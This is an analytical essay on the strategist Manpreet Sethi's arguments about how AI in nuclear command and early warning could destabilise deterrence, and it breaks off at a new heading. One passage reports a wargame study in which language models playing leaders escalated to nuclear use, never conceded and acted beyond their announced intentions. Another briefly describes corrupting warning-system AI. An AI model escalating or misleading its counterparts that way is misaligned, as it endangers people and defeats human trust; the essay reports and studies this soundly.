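# Manpreet Sethi on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications

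## Nuclear command systems and Sethi's writing on AI

Manpreet Sethi, a nuclear strategist in New Delhi, argues that artificial intelligence (AI) can raise the risk of nuclear war even if no machine ever has the authority to launch a weapon. Public discussion of AI and nuclear weapons tends to start from the launch decision, and there is wide agreement that a human should make it. Sethi (2026) shares that view in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* but looks at what happens before the decision. Militaries increasingly use AI to gather intelligence, process data and identify targets, and the results reach the person who has to decide. Sethi argues that AI can influence the decision even when a human makes it, because the decision rests on data that software has collected and interpreted. A system formally outside nuclear command can therefore still affect whether deterrence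 holds in a crisis.

### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, communication links and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders. Each nuclear-armed state arranges its system differently and keeps much of it secret, but the American and Russian systems, which are the best documented, follow roughly the same sequence.

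A nuclear early warning system consists of satellites, ground radars and the people who interpret their data. Infrared sensors on the satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after ignition, and some minutes later the radars can track the missile itself. Sunlight on clouds or an innocent space launch can produce a signal that resembles an attack, so software has to separate hostile missiles from everything else that is hot or bright. AI is an obvious tool for this kind of pattern recognition.

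Duty officers at a warning centre then try to determine whether the signal is real. They compare satellite data with radar data, and both with what the intelligence services know about the adversary's submarines, troops and leaders. Combining sources in this way is called intelligence fusion, and Sethi expects AI to do it very quickly and with more sources than before.

A person assessing a missile warning can still stop a false alarm. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction, partly because five missiles made no sense as an opening attack and partly because ground radar showed nothing. The likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov's job was to describe the situation to his superiors, which is the part of the process that concerns Sethi. He had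 no authority to launch missiles.

If a warning passes these checks, it goes to the leader with launch authority. Officers explain how many missiles are coming, where they will probably land, how much time remains and what responses the military has prepared. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and the checks use up part of that time. AI could be used here for decision support, meaning that it informs or advises the leader without making the decision. It might summarise the evidence, estimate what the adversary intends, or draft and rank the options.

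The last step is the order to launch. Codes prove that it comes from someone authorised to give it, communications links carry it to submarines, silos and air bases, and crews verify it and fire. Using AI at this step could mean letting a machine release weapons. People who call for a human in the loop, meaning that a machine cannot act until a person approves, usually want to prevent this. A state could follow that rule fully while software did most of the work at every earlier stage. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias, and a leader with ten minutes left to decide would struggle to resist it.

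The wording of American policy seems to cover earlier stages of a decision. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) reports that, under the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States will keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. It is unclear how much human involvement "informing" requires, and SIPRI notes that academics still disagree about what meaningful human control is.

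### The deterrence terms behind the argument

Better information would sometimes help, but Sethi expects it to cause trouble for reasons that come from nuclear deterrence theory. In that theory, each side's safety depends on its confidence that it could retaliate.

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. While both sides have it, neither gains by striking first in a crisis, because retaliation would do the attacker comparable or worse damage. This condition is called crisis stability. States protect their second-strike capability by putting missiles on mobile vehicles and hard-to-find submarines. Crisis stability breaks down if one government comes to believe that a "splendid first strike" is possible. Strategists use this term for an attack that destroys the other side's nuclear forces, or its command system, so thoroughly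 that no retaliation follows. Even a mistaken belief can do harm, because a government that fears such an attack has a reason to keep its own weapons on high alert, or to use them while it still can.

High alert usually means some form of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after a report of incoming missiles but before they land. The policy protects an arsenal from being destroyed on the ground, but it relies on the report being right. It is one route to inadvertent escalation, in which events lead to nuclear use that neither side wanted or planned.

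A no-first-use pledge, which commits a state to using nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack, has the opposite effect. India has such a policy, but the doctrine that its Cabinet Committee on Security published in January 2003 retains the option of a nuclear response to a major biological or chemical attack on India or on Indian forces anywhere. Under the same doctrine, India would answer a nuclear first strike with "massive" retaliation.

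A state that plans to absorb a first strike before retaliating, as India does, has less need than others to fire within minutes, but its weapons must survive the strike. The fear that AI might help an adversary find mobile missiles and submarines therefore bears on India, although Sethi wrote the 2026 brief about nuclear-armed states in general. SIPRI records that in 2025, in talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, India called human judgement and oversight over autonomous weapons essential, but that it has not endorsed the declarations from the international summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM.

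### Sethi's posts and the writing on AI

Sethi is a Distinguished Fellow at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies in New Delhi (formerly the Centre for Air Power Studies) and has led its nuclear security project for about twenty years, according to the centre's profile, *Dr Manpreet Sethi*. The work includes a regular course on nuclear strategy that more than 1,600 Indian officers and officials have taken. Sethi is also Senior Research Adviser at the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a Seoul-based group of former officials, diplomats and experts. In July 2024, as Starkey (2024) announced, Sethi joined the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' Science and Security Board, which sets the Doomsday Clock each year.

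AI seems to first appear in Sethi's published work in *Mounting Nuclear Risks*, an October 2020 policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. Sethi (2020) sought to explain why the danger of nuclear use was growing although the world's stock of warheads had fallen from 70,000 in 1986 to 14,000. Sethi thought inadvertent escalation was the greatest risk of the time and blamed politics, doctrine and three new technologies: hypersonic missiles, cyberattacks on NC3, and AI, which the brief covered last, in three sentences. Hypersonic missiles fly fast and manoeuvre, so a state that detects one cannot be sure where it will land or whether it carries a nuclear warhead, and will tend to assume the worst. A state with a small arsenal might then move to launch on warning. Cyberattacks on NC3 might make a government fear for its sensors, panic and strike early.

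Those sentences concern retaliation more than warning. Sethi accepted that states wanted to keep nuclear decisions in human hands, but thought they might come to rely on machines anyway if they believed that "automaticity" in retaliation strengthened deterrence. Killing a country's leaders before they can respond achieves less if retaliation does not depend on them, and the Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, on this logic in the 1980s. Sethi did not discuss any such system, but warned that nobody yet knew how the machines would behave in a crisis or how they would affect efforts to control escalation. The brief's passage on hypersonic missiles already contained the idea that became central later, that a decision can go wrong because of the information behind it.

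*Understanding Pathways to Nuclear Escalation in Southern Asia* (Sethi 2024), published in November 2024, introduces five papers by Indian, Pakistani and American authors on how a nuclear war might start in the region. The volume grew out of a working group that Sethi chaired with Matthew Bunn of Harvard. Sethi still lists AI and autonomous weapons alongside cyber weapons, long-range precision missiles, missile defences and hypersonic weapons, and says briefly that they may speed up battle and "bring in poorly understood biases and problems". Sethi does not specify whether the biases lie in the data, the software or the officers who use it. Sethi's argument that AI adds to instability is clearer. States adopt AI to make faster and stronger decisions, but in a crisis each side is bound to believe the worst of the other and act on it.

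The introduction's remarks on inadvertence and speed are its most relevant to the later argument, though they do not mention AI. Some people object that nuclear war cannot be inadvertent, because somebody has to give the order. Sethi agrees that somebody does, but replies that panic, the fog of war or a misreading of the enemy can lead that person to a decision no one had planned. The 2026 claim about AI is similar in that a human makes the decision and the problem lies in what led up to it.

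Sethi argues that deterrence depends on the certainty of retaliation, not its speed, and proposes that states formally renounce launch on warning. If that is right, a state whose forces can survive an attack gives up little by slowing down, and speed becomes a much weaker reason for bringing AI into NC3, though it is one of the main ones. The argument is less reassuring for a state that doubts its forces would survive.

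The volume's contributors also rated false alarms and unauthorised launches as unlikely routes to nuclear use, which is some evidence against treating false alarms as the main danger in South Asia. Sethi suggests that this may be because India, Pakistan and China have not traditionally kept their weapons on hair-trigger alert. Tanvi Kulkarni, who wrote the opening chapter, points out that India and Pakistan would have only an hour or even a few minutes of warning. The low rating would be hard to justify if either country raised its alert levels in response to such short warning times.

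*Emerging Technologies and Southern Asian Nuclear Deterrence* (Akhtar and Sethi, 2024) covers new technologies and arms racing in the region. Sethi's first brief devoted entirely to AI, *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, appeared in January 2026 and runs to about six pages. Sethi describes four ways AI could unsettle deterrence: making states fear for their retaliatory forces, raising doubts about NC3 itself, leaving less time to decide, and leading states to overestimate an adversary's AI. The brief also proposes seven safeguards.

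The main change is that Sethi wrote in 2020 about the danger of machines that might take over retaliation, and in the 2026 brief mostly about the danger of systems that find, sort and speed up the information on which people act. Sethi argues from deterrence theory and cites a few earlier studies and news reports. The brief contains no experiment and no case of an AI system misleading a commander.

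These writings are few and make up a small part of Sethi's output. BASIC's *Dr Manpreet Sethi*, a 2026 profile from a think tank where Sethi is a non-resident fellow, credits Sethi with nine books, four monographs and 150 papers. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Manpreet Sethi*, a list of articles, talks and interviews, has more than seventy entries for 2020 to 2024, none with AI in the title. Titles are a rough guide, since the list includes the 2020 brief, which discusses AI, and other short passages on the subject may well exist. But Sethi appears to have only one article, talk or interview that is mainly about AI.

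Others have written on the subject at greater length. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) is a technical primer, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) is a full report. Sethi may yet add more as co-chair of the nuclear weapons expert network in a project that monitors new science and technology at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

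### The Bulletin board's statement of 2026

Sethi is also a member of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Science and Security Board, which moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight on 27 January 2026. The board's statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), explains the decision and addresses AI in nuclear command. The board wrote it collectively and does not credit passages to individual members, so its views on AI cannot be treated as Sethi's own, although some are close to those in the brief of the same month.

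The board regards military uses of AI in logistics and planning as relatively benign. It is more worried about command and control, especially decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons. It cites a recent remark by the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, that a human will always make the final decision but that AI could conceivably become part of the decision-support systems. The board replies that relying too heavily on black-box systems, whose inner workings users cannot inspect, "could present a serious danger" even with a human always in the loop.

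The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists board asks the United States, Russia and China to hold bilateral and multilateral talks on guidelines for AI in their militaries, particularly in nuclear command and control, but does not propose what the guidelines should contain. AI figures little in the board's account of why nuclear danger grew during 2025. Its section on nuclear risk covers three regional conflicts, the collapse of arms control and the growth of arsenals, and mentions military AI once, in a list of fields where the major powers are racing one another.

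## How AI could lead to a nuclear miscalculation

All four risks Sethi describes work through human decisions, and one of them, a shortage of time, makes the others worse. A leader who could have a doubtful report checked if given a day probably could not do so in five minutes.

### Less time to decide

Sethi grants that AI could give leaders a fuller picture sooner, and so more time to think, by collecting and analysing data faster than a staff can. But when both sides use AI, they lose that extra time because each has to respond faster. Militaries divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A force that uses AI to complete these steps sooner can strike sooner, and an opponent who knows this has to respond sooner too. Sethi expects leaders in that position to weigh fewer alternatives and to escalate in quick steps that are hard to reverse, while diplomats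 have less time to reach a settlement.

Whether AI gives leaders more time to decide probably depends on the stage of the crisis, a distinction Sethi does not draw. AI does not make a ballistic missile fly faster, so once one is in the air, quicker analysis should give the defender more time to decide. But both sides can use AI to speed up the manoeuvring and conventional fighting that would probably come first, which can cancel the gain. The argument is therefore stronger for the hours and days before a launch than for the last half hour, when the missile is in flight.

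Leaders already have little time to decide in the last half hour before a nuclear strike. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) calculated how much time an American president would have to order the launch of land-based missiles after radar had confirmed a Russian attack on their base at Minot, North Dakota. The president would have 14 minutes if the attack used an ordinary warhead on its usual trajectory, but only 2 if it used a hypersonic glide vehicle, which flies low and so comes into radar view late. Neither calculation involves AI, but software that saved three minutes would matter far more in the second case.

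There is better evidence that AI speeds up conventional war. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the Maven Smart System, American software that combines sensor data and helps identify targets. Twenty people using it in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than two thousand had in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior American commanders in minutes rather than hours or days. Iran could not reply with nuclear weapons, so the war is weak evidence of how a nuclear-armed opponent would react to attacks at that pace. Sethi, quoting a 2018 volume by a centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, worries that such speed "could limit options for de-escalation".

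Sethi uses the Cuban Missile Crisis to show the value of going slowly. President Kennedy answered the Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962 with a naval blockade, which, Sethi argues, gave both sides time for a political solution. An air strike, which several of Kennedy's advisers favoured, would have left Moscow much less room to seek one. Early intelligence also gave Kennedy time, because an American spy plane had photographed the missile sites and he could deliberate in secret for most of a week before announcing the blockade. AI could help a government get such information early, but armed forces organised for speed might make a slow response harder to choose.

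Leaders might also fail to use the extra time. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Dennis Phua argues that warning is much easier to speed up than interpretation. Software can flag unusual troop movements in seconds, but working out whether they are a bluff, a signal to a domestic audience or preparation for war still takes judgement and consultation with allies. Leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to settle on an interpretation, so a faster warning may just lead them to take precautions sooner. Even if the warning system made no mistakes, the other side could see forces moving and react, and both governments would then be responding partly to the effects of their own caution.

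### Trust in the machine's answer

Sethi also thinks AI could separate a decision from its political and human setting. In Sethi's view, deterrence is a "mind game" between people and no crisis is like the last, so getting out of one takes intuition and improvisation that software lacks. Messmer (2025) similarly argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI systems learn from many examples, but there have been few nuclear crises, so a system trained on other kinds of crisis could miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND paper based on three expert workshops, points out that the same shortage of experience limits human judgement too.

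Bad advice from an AI system does harm only if someone follows it, and Sethi considers it inevitable that people will trust machines more. The 2026 brief does not use the term "automation bias" or cite research on it. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 AI systems would play parts of military war games better than people do. Once that happens, they wrote, commanders will probably rate an AI system's suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers. They call this "potentially unjustified trust" because success at games and everyday tasks is poor evidence of competence in a nuclear war. Workshop participants disagreed over whether anyone would let a computer influence a nuclear decision. Some could not imagine it, and the split seemed to be generational.

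In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to AI advice in a military task. Their study, published in a journal in 2024, covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds, they did ten harder ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong, and participants could keep or change their answer.

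Participants changed their answers 23% of the time overall. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with some, and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it than no knowledge does. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. These figures measure reliance on AI, which is only sometimes a mistake, because the advice was often correct.

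The newer study by Kahn and colleagues distinguishes between following wrong AI advice and rejecting correct advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same aircraft task. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using the easier trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer and the participant could check the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of those trials and the public in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the public about 18%, according to a statistical model that adjusts for skill and other differences. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's.

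This is mildly encouraging about military training, although the study cannot show that training caused the difference. It also suggests that people ignore good machine advice more often than they accept bad advice. That tendency helps protect against false alarms, but it is dangerous when the machine indicates that there is no threat. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of a civilian aircraft.

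None of this research comes close to testing how a head of state would respond to a nuclear alert in the middle of the night. The cadets identified aircraft in a survey, and its design could not detect errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert. Kahn and colleagues also report earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. This is a concern for nuclear warning, where a system might perform well for decades before it fails. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain experience with AI. People may gain experience of routine use quickly, but they cannot practise on real nuclear attacks.

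### What one alarm is worth

Stanislav Petrov, who reported the 1983 Soviet alarm as a malfunction, is the standard example of someone who did not defer to the machine. According to Messmer, Petrov knew the warning system was new and relatively untested, and he was later officially reprimanded for not following protocol. A small calculation shows why his scepticism was sound.

The numbers that follow are an illustration and do not come from Sethi. Suppose that the chance of an attack at a given moment is 1 in 10,000. The warning system detects 99% of real attacks, and when there is no attack it gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000. In a million such moments there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 1,000 false alarms. So of roughly 1,100 alarms, only 99 would be real:

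P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 9%

Even if a warning system sounds almost perfect, about ten out of eleven of its alarms would be false, because attacks are so rare. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance of an attack rises to about 99%. If the second sensor shows nothing, the chance drops to about 1 in 1,000. Petrov was in roughly this situation, with a satellite alarm but no confirmation from ground radar.

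A second alarm that would repeat any error in the first adds almost no evidence, so the chance of an attack stays near 9%. If instead one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also sets off the second, two alarms together mean only about an even chance of attack.

Using AI to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data can be very useful or quite dangerous, depending on whether the sources are independent. It could expose a false alarm within seconds. But if the same software interprets all three feeds, or two of them draw on the same original data, a single error can look like independent confirmation. An officer who sees only a combined verdict with a high confidence score has no easy way to tell the difference.

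Officers' initial estimate of the chance of attack matters as much as the sensors. If a tense week leads them to put it at 1 in 100, a single alarm from the same system raises it to about 91%. Fused intelligence about an adversary's troops and submarines helps set the initial estimate, so an error in that intelligence can make a later false alarm far more convincing.

American doctrine already requires this kind of independence. Satellites and radars, which work on different physical principles, must both detect an attack before the United States can launch its land-based missiles on warning. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that hypersonic weapons might lead the United States to relax this rule and accept two different infrared observations from satellites. They think the two signals would be distinct enough to count as confirmation. The change would give the president extra minutes, but the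 sensors would have more in common, and the calculation shows the harm that could result.

### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

The first risk in the brief is that AI might reveal mobile missiles on land or submarines in the deep ocean by recognising patterns across many sensors. A state that relies on hiding these weapons may then put them on high alert or build countermeasures. Sethi mentions Russia's Poseidon, an autonomous nuclear-armed underwater drone meant to get past American defences.

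Fetter and Sankaran examined how hard it would be to find nuclear forces. Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together about 30% of the time over land. Radar works at night and through cloud, and small radar satellites have become cheap enough that hundreds or thousands could watch the ground almost continuously. Submarines are much harder to find, since one moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable waves on the surface.

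Software would then have to pick out the right objects while the adversary tried to fool it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile launcher that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry, one among hundreds of thousands on Soviet roads. A state may also save its best deceptions for wartime, so that an attacker can't test its software against them beforehand.

A launcher that has been found can still drive away during the 20 to 40 minutes that long-range missiles take to arrive. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attacker would need several warheads, perhaps a dozen, for each launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen if the launcher could use several roads or leave them. Geist and Lohn reach a less reassuring result for weapons based nearby, because one or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close range could cover a launcher. Where an adversary bases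 its weapons may therefore matter as much as how good its AI is.

Fetter and Sankaran conclude that a capable state should be able to use concealment and deception to defeat persistent tracking, but they doubt that every state would feel safe without also building more weapons. According to a summary by CISSM, the University of Maryland centre where both are researchers, they also consider one-sided strategic advantages unlikely and warn of false confidence.

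Sethi similarly argues that however good AI makes a first strike, no attacker can be certain of escaping retaliation, and that this uncertainty preserves the basis of deterrence. That risk of retaliation should restrain an attacker who thinks it through, but it is less reassuring for the potential victim, who has to guess whether the attacker has done so. Horowitz writes that states less confident in their second-strike capability seem more likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways. If so, fear of a rival's AI could push an insecure state into riskier uses of its own.

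### Interference with command systems

The second risk in the brief is that a state loses confidence in NC3 itself. Encryption protects launch codes and orders, which helps prevent unauthorised use of the weapons. Sethi warns that an adversary able to break it could intercept messages or send false ones, and that even suspecting this could raise the risk of escalation. The brief attributes the threat to "AI advances in quantum computing", but quantum computing is a separate technology that uses the behaviour of matter at very small scales to do certain calculations. Fetter and Sankaran treat it separately from machine learning. The threat to encryption is real enough to plan for, but it would exist without AI.

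Sethi's other examples are more clearly risks from AI. AI-assisted hacking could expose secrets about nuclear forces, and a deepfake (a realistic synthetic video or recording) could show a national leader making a nuclear threat. A government could probably establish that such a video was false within a few hours, but it might not have that long during a crisis, when the public is alarmed and forces are already on alert.

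Geist and Lohn describe how an adversary could interfere with the AI itself. It could corrupt the data from which a system learns, or make small changes to what the system later observes so that it reaches the wrong conclusion. The second method does not require access to the system. They imagine a state that believes it has found a pattern of launches that the other side's warning software would classify as harmless. The state might be tempted to strike first even if that belief were wrong. The same weakness can also be stabilising, since a state that expects to deceive its rival's tracking software has less reason to fear for its missiles.

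### Inflated beliefs about a rival's AI

The fourth risk can arise even if the technology does not work. If a government thinks AI has given a rival a large military lead, Sethi expects it to consider striking first before it loses its deterrent, or to threaten early nuclear use to make up for its weakness. Conversely, a state with a policy of using nuclear weapons first may come to believe that AI has made a splendid first strike possible, which Sethi warns could be a huge miscalculation.

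Sethi quotes Geist and Lohn, who wrote that AI may be destabilising because it "works just well enough to feed uncertainty". In their paper, the sentence introduces the problem of tracking mobile missiles, so the brief's first and fourth risks are largely the same fear. Technical limits on tracking do not remove that fear, because a state that cannot see its rival's software has to guess how well it works, and military planners usually overestimate.

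Geist and Lohn suggest that such a fear may already have changed Russia's nuclear force. Russia had planned to rely more on mobile missiles and to scrap its large silo-based ones. It then invested in a new silo-based missile, Sarmat, apparently because its leaders doubted that the mobile launchers would survive advances in American capabilities. Missiles in silos are easy to find, which would push Russia towards launch on warning. AI was only one of the American capabilities that Russia feared, and Geist and Lohn are inferring Russian motives from outside. Trinkunas and Lin, in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), suggest that hype about new technology affects which weapons states test and field before any crisis begins.

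## Why humans should keep control, and by what safeguards

Sethi argues that nuclear decisions should be left to people because machines lack abilities that a crisis calls for, and because a state whose weapons can survive an attack does not need a machine's speed. Progress in AI has weakened the first reason, at least as Sethi states it, but does not affect the second.

### What machines might lack in a crisis

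Sethi expects software to play the game of deterrence "clinically" because it lacks intuition and inventiveness. There is now some evidence on how AI systems behave in the role of a national leader.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair met in six games and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, picking from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic and conventional moves to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a choice with a more escalatory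 one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76%. All-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated choices that were already extreme. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession. GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most under a deadline, with its use of tactical nuclear weapons rising from 17% of games without one to all games with one.

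The rules explain some of this. The side that chose the more escalatory action took territory from the more restrained side in proportion to the gap between their actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The game could not end in a negotiated settlement. No humans played for comparison, although Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Payne also accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and newer models have since replaced all three.

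The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what an AI adviser would recommend in a real crisis. The effect of deadlines is more worrying, although the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not be the only cause. A military might test a model in exercises without deadlines, find it cautious, and then rely on it with ten minutes left to decide.

These models do not fit Sethi's picture of a clinical player well. They kept track of reputations, guessed at each other's beliefs and bluffed. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, which built trust. Once the conflict turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced. Payne's game could not test whether the models would invent a way out, because they had to choose from a list. The settlement of the Cuban crisis included a secret American promise to withdraw missiles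 from Turkey, and the game did not allow such a bargain.

AI systems also produce original mathematics now, including proofs of conjectures that had been open for decades, so the claim that AI lacks creativity is no longer true in general. But mathematicians, and often programs, can check a proof. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They are writing about AI in general, but managing a nuclear crisis is an extremely open-ended task. Nobody can check a recommendation before acting on it, or find out afterwards what the alternative would have led to. There are also few past crises to train on, as Messmer points out.

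These are firmer grounds for caution than a lack of creativity, but they apply to people too. No crisis between great powers has ended in nuclear use, but Payne points out that this apparently good record for human judgement may be survivorship bias, since only crises that ended this way are available for study. With so few cases, nobody can show whether a machine would do better or worse than a leader. Although that does not prove that people are good at making the decision, it is probably reason enough, given the stakes, not to hand it over.

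Accountability would be a reason to keep humans in control even if AI became better than people at managing crises. A leader who orders a nuclear strike can be made to give reasons for it, and an adversary can bargain with a leader whose word commits the state. Sethi asks governments to retain "human responsibility" but does not develop the point. Accountability is a strong argument against letting a machine decide. The case against letting one advise is less clear, although a leader who approves a recommendation without being able to assess it is accountable only in name.

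### Why a state can afford to wait

A simple model, which does not come from Sethi, shows why deterrence could depend on the certainty of retaliation and not on its speed. Suppose an attacker hopes to gain G from a first strike, would suffer damage C from retaliation, and thinks retaliation will come with probability p. Striking looks worthwhile only if

G > p × C

If the damage would be a hundred times the gain, even a 1% chance of retaliation cancels the gain. In this calculation, delaying retaliation matters only if it makes retaliation less likely. A ten-hour delay changes that chance very little for submarines at sea, but half an hour could change it a lot for missiles in silos that the enemy can target. Sethi believes that India, Pakistan and China all have forces that would survive.

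The formula assumes that the alternative to striking is peace. In a crisis, a leader may instead expect to be attacked anyway, so striking first can seem less bad even if retaliation is certain. Lower alert levels help here. Sethi argues that if one side visibly cannot launch immediately, the other side feels less pressure to use its weapons before it loses them. Waiting also gives a government time to learn whether the warhead that hit it was nuclear or conventional.

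Sethi argues for no first use partly because it costs less. A credible first strike requires a large arsenal of accurate missiles with several warheads each, a command system that can coordinate simultaneous attacks, and strong defences against the enemy's surviving weapons. A state that plans only to retaliate does not have to destroy the enemy's arsenal. It can threaten cities and other things the enemy values, which takes fewer and less precise weapons.

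It would also have less use for AI in its nuclear forces, although Sethi does not draw this conclusion. Because cities do not move, a force meant to retaliate against them does not need to track mobile launchers in real time. The policy has an obvious moral problem, since it rests on a threat to kill civilians. Sethi also notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states would have to change their policy, which she calls a steep climb.

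The need for certain retaliation can also be an argument for automation, since a system like the Soviet Perimeter could retaliate even after the leaders were dead. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people have less control. Sethi's argument can meet this objection only if human command can survive an attack as well as the weapons can. In 2003, India's cabinet committee approved alternate chains of command for retaliation, which address the same problem while keeping the decision with humans. This avoids the main danger of automation, that a machine might "retaliate" against an attack that never happened.

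### The seven safeguards

Sethi lists seven safeguards in the 2026 brief with little explanation and does not say which risk each would reduce, though the risk is fairly clear for most of them.

| Safeguard | Risk it would reduce | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gap the launch command from decision support and early warning | A software fault or intrusion that sets off a launch | A false warning can still mislead a leader |
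| Use AI only to support decisions, and possibly ban it from generating policy options | Software that replaces or narrows human judgement | Software still shapes the information behind the decision |
| Ban autonomous weapons for nuclear delivery | Loss of control over a nuclear weapon after its release | The fears that lead states to build such weapons |
| Give people more room to intervene and slow things down at every stage | Too little time to decide | The pace set by the adversary |
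| Ban AI applications that maliciously manipulate data in NC3 | False data, and loss of trust in NC3 | Secret development |
| Ban cyberattacks on NC3 and crisis communication channels | Fear of losing command in a crisis | Spying that looks like preparation for an attack |
| Keep secure and trusted crisis channels, both electronic and human | Misread intentions and deepfakes | A leader who will not pick up the phone |

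An air gap means that no data connection runs between two computer systems. Suppose warning software mistakes reflected sunlight for a missile attack. In a badly designed system without an air gap, that result could pass straight into the software that controls the weapons. An air gap would stop it at a screen, but people could still pass the false warning on. An officer could read the screen and brief the leader, who could believe the briefing and order a launch. The crews would check the codes and find them genuine, because the codes verify who gave the order but not whether the attack was real.

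An air gap is still worth having, because it rules out the worst technical failure and gives people a chance to doubt the warning. It is imperfect even as a technical barrier, since engineers must carry updates and data across it. Protecting the leader from a false warning takes other measures, above all sensors that do not share the same errors and enough time to compare their readings.

The possible ban on AI-generated policy options would cover more of the decision process. Sethi would leave "pre-determined policy options" to human decision-makers. On a plain reading, AI could still combine sensor data, translate intercepted messages or summarise the evidence, but it could not list options such as a limited strike, full retaliation or waiting. This matters because whoever writes the list has already made part of the choice, and a leader in a hurry is unlikely to look beyond it.

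Harder cases lie in between. An AI system might estimate the casualties from each option on a list that people wrote, which in practice could amount to ranking the options. It might also choose the targets that officers later use to build the options. Sethi does not say how the ban would treat either case, and the word "potentially" before the ban suggests that the proposal is tentative. The ban would also exclude a good way out of a crisis if only the software had found it. This drawback looks small for now because Payne's models never chose a concession, although the rules of the game gave them little reason to concede.

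The ban on autonomous delivery would apply to the Poseidon drone, which Russia would presumably give up only if it felt sure of its other weapons. A state can likewise slow things down safely only if its forces survive the delay.

None of the seven safeguards restricts the use of AI to find mobile missiles and submarines, the first risk in the brief. Only crisis channels might help a little with the fourth risk, inflated beliefs about a rival's AI. The measures in the 2024 introduction come closer to dealing with both risks. A state has less to fear from a rival's tracking software if the rival keeps its weapons on low alert and has not built the forces for a first strike. In 2024, Sethi also proposed that states commit not to attack each other's nuclear command, including its supporting satellites, which is broader than the brief's ban on cyberattacks.

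### Promises that nobody can verify

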